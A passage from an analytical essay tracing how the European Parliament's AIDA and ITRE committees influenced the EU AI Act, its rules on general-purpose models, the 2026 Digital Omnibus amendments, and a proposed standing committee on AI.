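Maydell saw that this could leave small firms responsible for technology they did not understand. She proposed that the original developer "shall work with users" and give them technical help, within the limits of trade secrecy. But she wrote in her explanation that she did not mean to make this exchange mandatory, so a small firm might have had no way of getting the information it needed.

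The original developer would also have had to enter its system in an EU database, so that the public could see which systems were on the market. Read literally, her amendment to the database article would have replaced the Commission's register of high-risk systems with one for general-purpose systems, though this may have been a drafting error.

She called the exemption "essential to allowing European businesses to compete and innovate". This is doubtful, given AIDA's own evidence that few of the leading digital companies were European. Exempting the developers of general-purpose systems would have helped large American companies at least as much, while leaving the legal work to European firms that built products on those systems.

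ITRE dropped the recital, the article, the definition and the register from its final opinion. Its members may have disagreed with the exemption, or the subject may have fallen outside ITRE's share of the law. Nicola Beer, a German liberal and one of the shadow rapporteurs on ITRE's opinion, tabled amendments on general-purpose AI in Legal Affairs and in the lead committees, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)*. This gives some support to the second explanation.

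Beer's definition in Legal Affairs was almost word for word the same as Maydell's. Her later version for the lead committees was stricter, because it would have required the original developer to meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to pass on essential information.

None of this can have come from AIDA's report, which treated AI as a set of tools for narrow tasks.

### New duties

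ITRE wanted to add to the law as well as lighten it. The Commission's proposal required companies that supplied high-risk systems to register them in an EU database. ITRE wanted users, meaning the organisations that put the systems to work, to register as well, which Maydell's draft had not required. An employer would have had to make an entry before using AI to screen job applicants, and another for each further high-risk use. The public could then have found out who was using these systems as well as who was selling them.

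ITRE also asked for:

- proof that a high-risk system from outside the EU had met the Act's requirements at every stage of its development;
- security updates for the lifetime of a product;
- a wider definition of "serious incident", to include serious damage to a person's fundamental rights.

A few late changes had the opposite effect. Under the Commission's text, a part counted as a "safety component" if it had a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. ITRE required both conditions, which would have narrowed the category.

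Some of the social and environmental language came from Kumpula-Natri, AIDA's first vice-chair. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 113 amendments by her to the Act. ITRE adopted almost verbatim her passages on discriminatory bias in data and on designing AI to use less energy. It did not adopt her proposals to make codes of conduct mandatory for all AI or to give trade unions access to documentation. The adopted passages are the best textual evidence of what an AIDA member added after Maydell's draft, and they have little to do with competitiveness, so the members the two committees shared brought more than one outlook into ITRE.

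These additions probably helped the opinion win broad support. The minutes of the vote, the European Parliament's *Processo verbale* (2022), show that every Green and S&D member who voted was in favour, as were the groups to the right of the EPP whose members had abstained on AIDA's report. Marc Botenga and Marisa Matias of The Left cast the two votes against, while their colleague Elena Kountoura voted for the opinion.

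### How closely the two committees agreed

| ITRE's final opinion | Nearest point in AIDA's adopted report | Match | In the Commission's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD-based definition of AI | Cooperation with like-minded democracies | Partial | Partly; its definition drew on the OECD's |
| Research exemption | More money and better data access for research | Partial | Largely implied |
| Best efforts on data quality | Removing bias is not always fully possible | Partial | No; it required error-free data |
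| Guidance on benchmarking | Consistent enforcement across the EU | No clear match | No |
| Sandboxes for testing before sale | The same | Match | Yes |
| EU-wide sandbox programme | Support for sandboxes in general | Partial | No |
| Relief for small firms | Data access, and protection from dominant companies | Partial | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Advisory council | No new body | No clear match | No; the Board could invite experts |
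| Registration by users | Transparency in general terms | No clear match | No; only suppliers registered |

The only full match is on regulatory sandboxes, which the Commission had already included in its April 2021 proposal, more than six months before Voss presented his draft, so ITRE did not need AIDA as a source for the idea. Data quality may be better evidence of AIDA's influence, because ITRE disagreed with the Commission and Voss's draft had expressed similar doubts about perfect data. But anyone who had worked with large data sets could have raised the same objection.

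Maydell's introduction to the opinion does not mention AIDA. This was unsurprising in March, when AIDA had not yet adopted its report, but AIDA was still missing from it in June, after the plenary had endorsed the report. The omission is only weak evidence that ITRE worked independently of AIDA, because ITRE left the introduction unchanged even where its own amendments had made it out of date.

The tone also differs from AIDA's. AIDA feared losing a race with China and America. Maydell did not mention China, and she treated America as a partner on definitions and a model for benchmarking. She worried mostly about the burden the law would place on European firms, a more traditional concern for an industry committee, and wrote that companies, especially small ones, needed help to "remain competitive and creative" under the new rules.

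### The complaint about Voss

In March 2022, several officials in the Parliament warned against exaggerating the link between AIDA's report and the AI Act, according to Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*. They said that an own-initiative report only sends a political message and that the negotiations on the law would be much tougher. Table.Media, by contrast, reported the day after AIDA's vote that the committee's findings would feed into the work on the Act, but it did not say how.

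Bertuzzi also reported that an unnamed colleague had accused Voss of trying to link the two files. Voss had an obvious reason to do so, because if AIDA endorsed his views on risk and sandboxes, he could cite its report when arguing for them in Legal Affairs. He got his text on both subjects into the report, along with a passage on AI in law enforcement, but the members kept the dispute over facial recognition out of it.

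The accusation has little bearing on ITRE. Voss worked on the law through the Legal Affairs Committee, which was due to vote on his opinion on 13 July, a month after ITRE had finished, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Josianne Cutajar’s report for opinion adopted by European Parliament Transport* (2022). Maydell was also working on both files, but Bertuzzi reported no similar complaint about her.

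## What reached the law, and what happened to the idea afterwards (2023–2026)

ITRE's opinion went to the two lead committees, IMCO and LIBE, which drafted the Parliament's version of the AI Act. The Parliament adopted that version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member governments and had settled its own position in December 2022. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

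Most of ITRE's main demands are in the Act in some form. This is weaker evidence of ITRE's influence than it looks, because the Commission or the Council usually wanted something similar.

### From ITRE's opinion to the Act

| ITRE's demand, June 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD-based definition of AI | Yes, but without "content" among the outputs | Yes, with "content" (Article 3(1)) | Commission, in part; the Council preferred to name techniques |
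| Research exemption | Yes | Yes (Article 2(6) and 2(8)) | Council |
| Best efforts on data quality | Similar | Yes (Article 10(3)) | Council |
| Guidance on benchmarking | Yes, in nearly the same words | Weaker (Article 15(2)) | Neither Commission nor Council |
| EU-wide sandbox programme | At least one sandbox per country, with EU-level ones optional | At least one per country (Article 57) | Commission and Council, but only as an option for governments |
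| Priority access and lower fees for small firms | Yes | Yes (Article 62) | Commission and Council |
| Advisory council | Yes, as an "advisory forum" | Yes (Article 67) | Council, as a subgroup of the AI Board |
| Registration by all users | Public bodies and the largest digital companies | Public bodies only (Article 49(3)) | Council, for public bodies |

The provision on benchmarking is the best evidence that ITRE changed the law. ITRE had wanted the AI Board to issue guidance together with national measurement bodies, and in 2023 the Parliament gave that job to a proposed AI Office. The negotiators then weakened the provision, and Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks in cooperation with measurement bodies and others. This is far less than the European institute Maydell first suggested, but the provision probably would not exist without ITRE.

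ITRE also influenced the rules for small firms. In 2023 the Parliament kept ITRE's provision limiting priority access to sandboxes to firms "established in the Union". The final Article 62 is looser, covering small firms with a registered office or a branch in the EU. Maydell's idea of simpler paperwork for small firms, which ITRE had dropped, came back through the Council and is now in Article 11.

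ITRE's view on data quality prevailed, but in the Council's wording. Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", a phrase from the Council's position of December 2022.

The research exemption had even wider support. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the lead committees' report, says the committees wanted to exclude systems built solely for scientific research and to exempt some open-source components. The Council also wanted a research exemption. The Parliament adopted a condition on fundamental rights similar to ITRE's, but the final text mentions only compliance with EU law. It does not exempt tests in real-world conditions.

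ITRE was less successful on sandboxes, the subject Maydell cared about most. The Act requires every EU country to set one up, which ITRE had called a desirable next step, but it does not create a single programme under the Commission.

The definition of AI took longest to settle. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and EU negotiators adopted a close version of it a month later, without the Commission's list of techniques. Maydell got what she wanted, but the OECD definition had many supporters by then, and the Parliament's text of June 2023 already used most of it.

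### General-purpose AI

Maydell had proposed exempting the developers of general-purpose systems, and ITRE dropped the idea. The law then went in nearly the opposite direction.

Maydell probably took the exemption from the governments. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, circulated a compromise text with the same structure. In both texts, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and a company that put one to a regulated use would count as the provider. Maydell's draft, dated three months later, also gives examples similar to those in the Slovenian text.

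By December 2022 the governments had changed their minds, and the Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and over the following months the Parliament went further. Its 2023 position required developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. Registration was the only one of these duties that Maydell had also wanted. The lead committees wanted the new AI Office to monitor the models and hold regular talks with their developers.

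In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. They again argued from competitiveness, worried about holding back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, but they did not prevail. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) credits the Council and the Parliament with adding the chapter on general-purpose models, which was not in the Commission's proposal.

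Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

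Part of Maydell's approach survived. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use still counts as the provider. But the model's developer is now legally required to share information with that company, which her draft had left voluntary. This probably helps European companies more than her exemption would have, since many of them build on models from abroad. So concern for competitiveness can be a reason for duties on developers as well as exemptions for them.

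### The claim that AIDA shaped the Parliament's position

Maydell and Voss wrote in their booklet on AIDA, published by the EPP Group, that the group's "innovation-promoting points" all ended up in AIDA's roadmap, and that this roadmap "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI". They listed sandboxes, exemptions for research and open-source software, and support for smaller companies. The booklet seems to date from around the start of 2024, because they look ahead to that year's European elections and describe the Act as not yet in force.

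The first part of the claim is an exaggeration. AIDA had cut the EPP's looser wording on sandboxes and Voss's exclusion for small firms. On research, it had mainly asked for money and data, not for an exemption from the law.

The second part is harder to test, since a committee can change how its members think without leaving a trace in a legal text. But the Parliament's main additions in 2023 do not look like AIDA's work. The lead committees proposed an independent AI Office, on which AIDA had avoided taking a position. They wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, which AIDA had also left unsettled. They also wrote rules for foundation models, whereas AIDA had described AI as a tool for narrow tasks. The clearest overlap is on regulatory sandboxes and the risk-based approach, but the Commission had already proposed both.

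The booklet also contains some hindsight. In the foreword, Manfred Weber, the group's leader, says that AIDA's members made sure there would be guardrails for "new powerful AI systems, such as ChatGPT", but AIDA had closed eight months before ChatGPT came out.

AIDA plausibly had some influence on the Act, since the co-rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, had both sat on the committee. Maydell and Voss's stronger claim is harder to accept, because they do not name any article of the Act that came from AIDA. They also wanted credit for their group before an election, while the officials who warned in March 2022 against exaggerating the link had less to gain.

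### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) to make the Act easier to carry out and less of a burden on companies. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, names two practical problems behind the proposal. Governments were late in appointing the authorities to enforce the Act, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

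The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament passed the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect less than a week before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

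The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, lists the main changes:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Machinery with AI in it only has to meet the safety rules for machinery.
- Some of the relief for small firms now extends to companies that have outgrown that category.
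- Companies may process personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk.
- The AI Office takes over more of the enforcement for certain general-purpose systems.
- There is a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026.

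In 2022 ITRE tried to narrow the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, but the 2024 Act kept the wider version. The omnibus narrows the term, though in a different way from ITRE. Features that merely assist users or improve performance no longer trigger the high-risk rules automatically, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone. The Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox, which Maydell had wanted four years earlier. National governments have an extra year, until August 2027, to open their own sandboxes.

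ITRE, an associated committee in 2022, had little formal part in the later changes to the AI Act. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes*, reported that the committees behind the original laws would lead on amending them, which for the AI Act again meant IMCO and LIBE. The European Parliament's final resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists opinions from the committees on transport, culture and legal affairs, but none from ITRE.

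ITRE discussed the wider package with Henna Virkkunen on 3 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. The Romanian version of ITRE's web page, *Comisia pentru industrie, cercetare și energie*, records hearings in February 2026 on the proposed European Competitiveness Fund and the EU's next research programme. Both are closer to AIDA's calls for investment than anything in the AI Act is.

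### Virkkunen and Voss

Virkkunen is the most powerful former member of both committees. She is now the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a reply to an EU advisory body, names her as responsible for the package.

The omnibus does not show that AIDA's ideas reached the law through her, because the Commission takes such decisions collectively and had a more recent and much better-known source for the argument. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on Europe's economic decline relative to the United States and China, naming the EU's digital rules among the obstacles. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) and *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Berjon) both connect the simplification drive to Draghi.

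Voss is still on the Legal Affairs Committee, and his recent work has not always favoured fewer rules. He wrote its report on copyright and generative AI, which the Parliament adopted in March 2026. The report calls for major changes to copyright law to deal with companies that train AI on protected works without permission, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*. Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that when the Commission presented the omnibus to members early that year, he urged them not to be rushed.

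A separate part of the Commission's package would amend the EU's data protection rules, another of his old causes. AIDA had refused to endorse his criticism of the GDPR. The governments agreed their position on this part in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Would simpler rules make Europe more competitive?

Supporters of the AI omnibus made much the same case as Voss had in 2021. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member and IMCO rapporteur, said the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies could grow in Europe and stay there. Others thought a pause was not enough. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, warned that settling for a delay would put off real reform while manufacturers and health technology firms were deciding where to invest. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) Group made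 a similar complaint in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push*. The group supported an early compromise but abstained in June.

Opponents saw the changes as deregulation. A study for IMCO, published in February 2026, found that the Commission's changes tended to weaken European standards on data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*. The Greens and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, although they welcomed the ban on sexual deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Michael McNamara, LIBE's rapporteur, said the amending law gave companies legal certainty and preserved the structure of the Act.

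McNamara's argument for the delay is the most convincing. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and as of October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Companies that follow such standards can presume that they comply with the law. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what terms like "appropriate" accuracy require, which is hardest for small firms. Maydell and Voss had already insisted in their booklet that the standards should be ready before the Act came into force.

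The broader claim that the AI Act was making Europe fall behind has much less support. The high-risk rules had never applied to anyone, so they cannot have caused the investment gap that AIDA described in 2022. They may have put off some investors who expected them to be costly, but delaying the rules does little to reassure those investors, because the same duties will still apply later. For this reason Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

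Berjon, writing about the data part of the package, argues that good regulation is a precondition for competitiveness because people and companies invest where they can rely on the rules. AIDA had made a similar argument about trust. If this reasoning is right, repeatedly changing a law's dates does harm, especially to companies that had already paid to comply.

### The proposal for a permanent committee

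In June 2026 the website of Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member of The Left, carried a letter from 45 members to the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups. The *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* asks for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. The signatories include 16 members of the EPP, 15 of S&D, nine of Renew and four of The Left. Five of the signatories are vice-presidents of the Parliament. No one from the Greens or the groups to the right of the EPP signed. Neither did Voss or Maydell, although Voss's 2021 draft had proposed a digital committee with legislative powers.

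Much of the letter resembles AIDA's report. The members write that Europe lags behind its main competitors in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale, and that it risks "structural dependence" on a technology central to its economy, democracy and security. They discuss weapons more than AIDA did, and warn that autonomous systems could make it easier for governments to start wars.

The biggest change is in how the 45 members treat superintelligence. Voss's draft had dismissed it as a hypothetical concept that might never be possible. The members mention it near the start, as something the United States and China may be competing to build, and compare this competition to earlier struggles for supremacy. They do not discuss whether anyone could control such a system. Their safety concerns are mostly about present problems, such as bias, misdiagnosis, job losses and errors in military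 systems. They have therefore come to treat superintelligence as a matter of competitiveness before seriously considering it as a danger in its own right.

The members promise that the new committee "would not displace" the work of existing ones, as those who drafted AIDA's mandate did in 2020. The promise would be harder to keep this time because a standing committee, unlike AIDA, normally amends draft laws. If the new committee received the next set of changes to the AI Act, IMCO and LIBE would lose a law they have led on twice. If it received no legislation, it would be closer to a permanent AIDA. In their letter, the members describe its role as strategy, scrutiny and coordination, but do not specify which laws it would handle.
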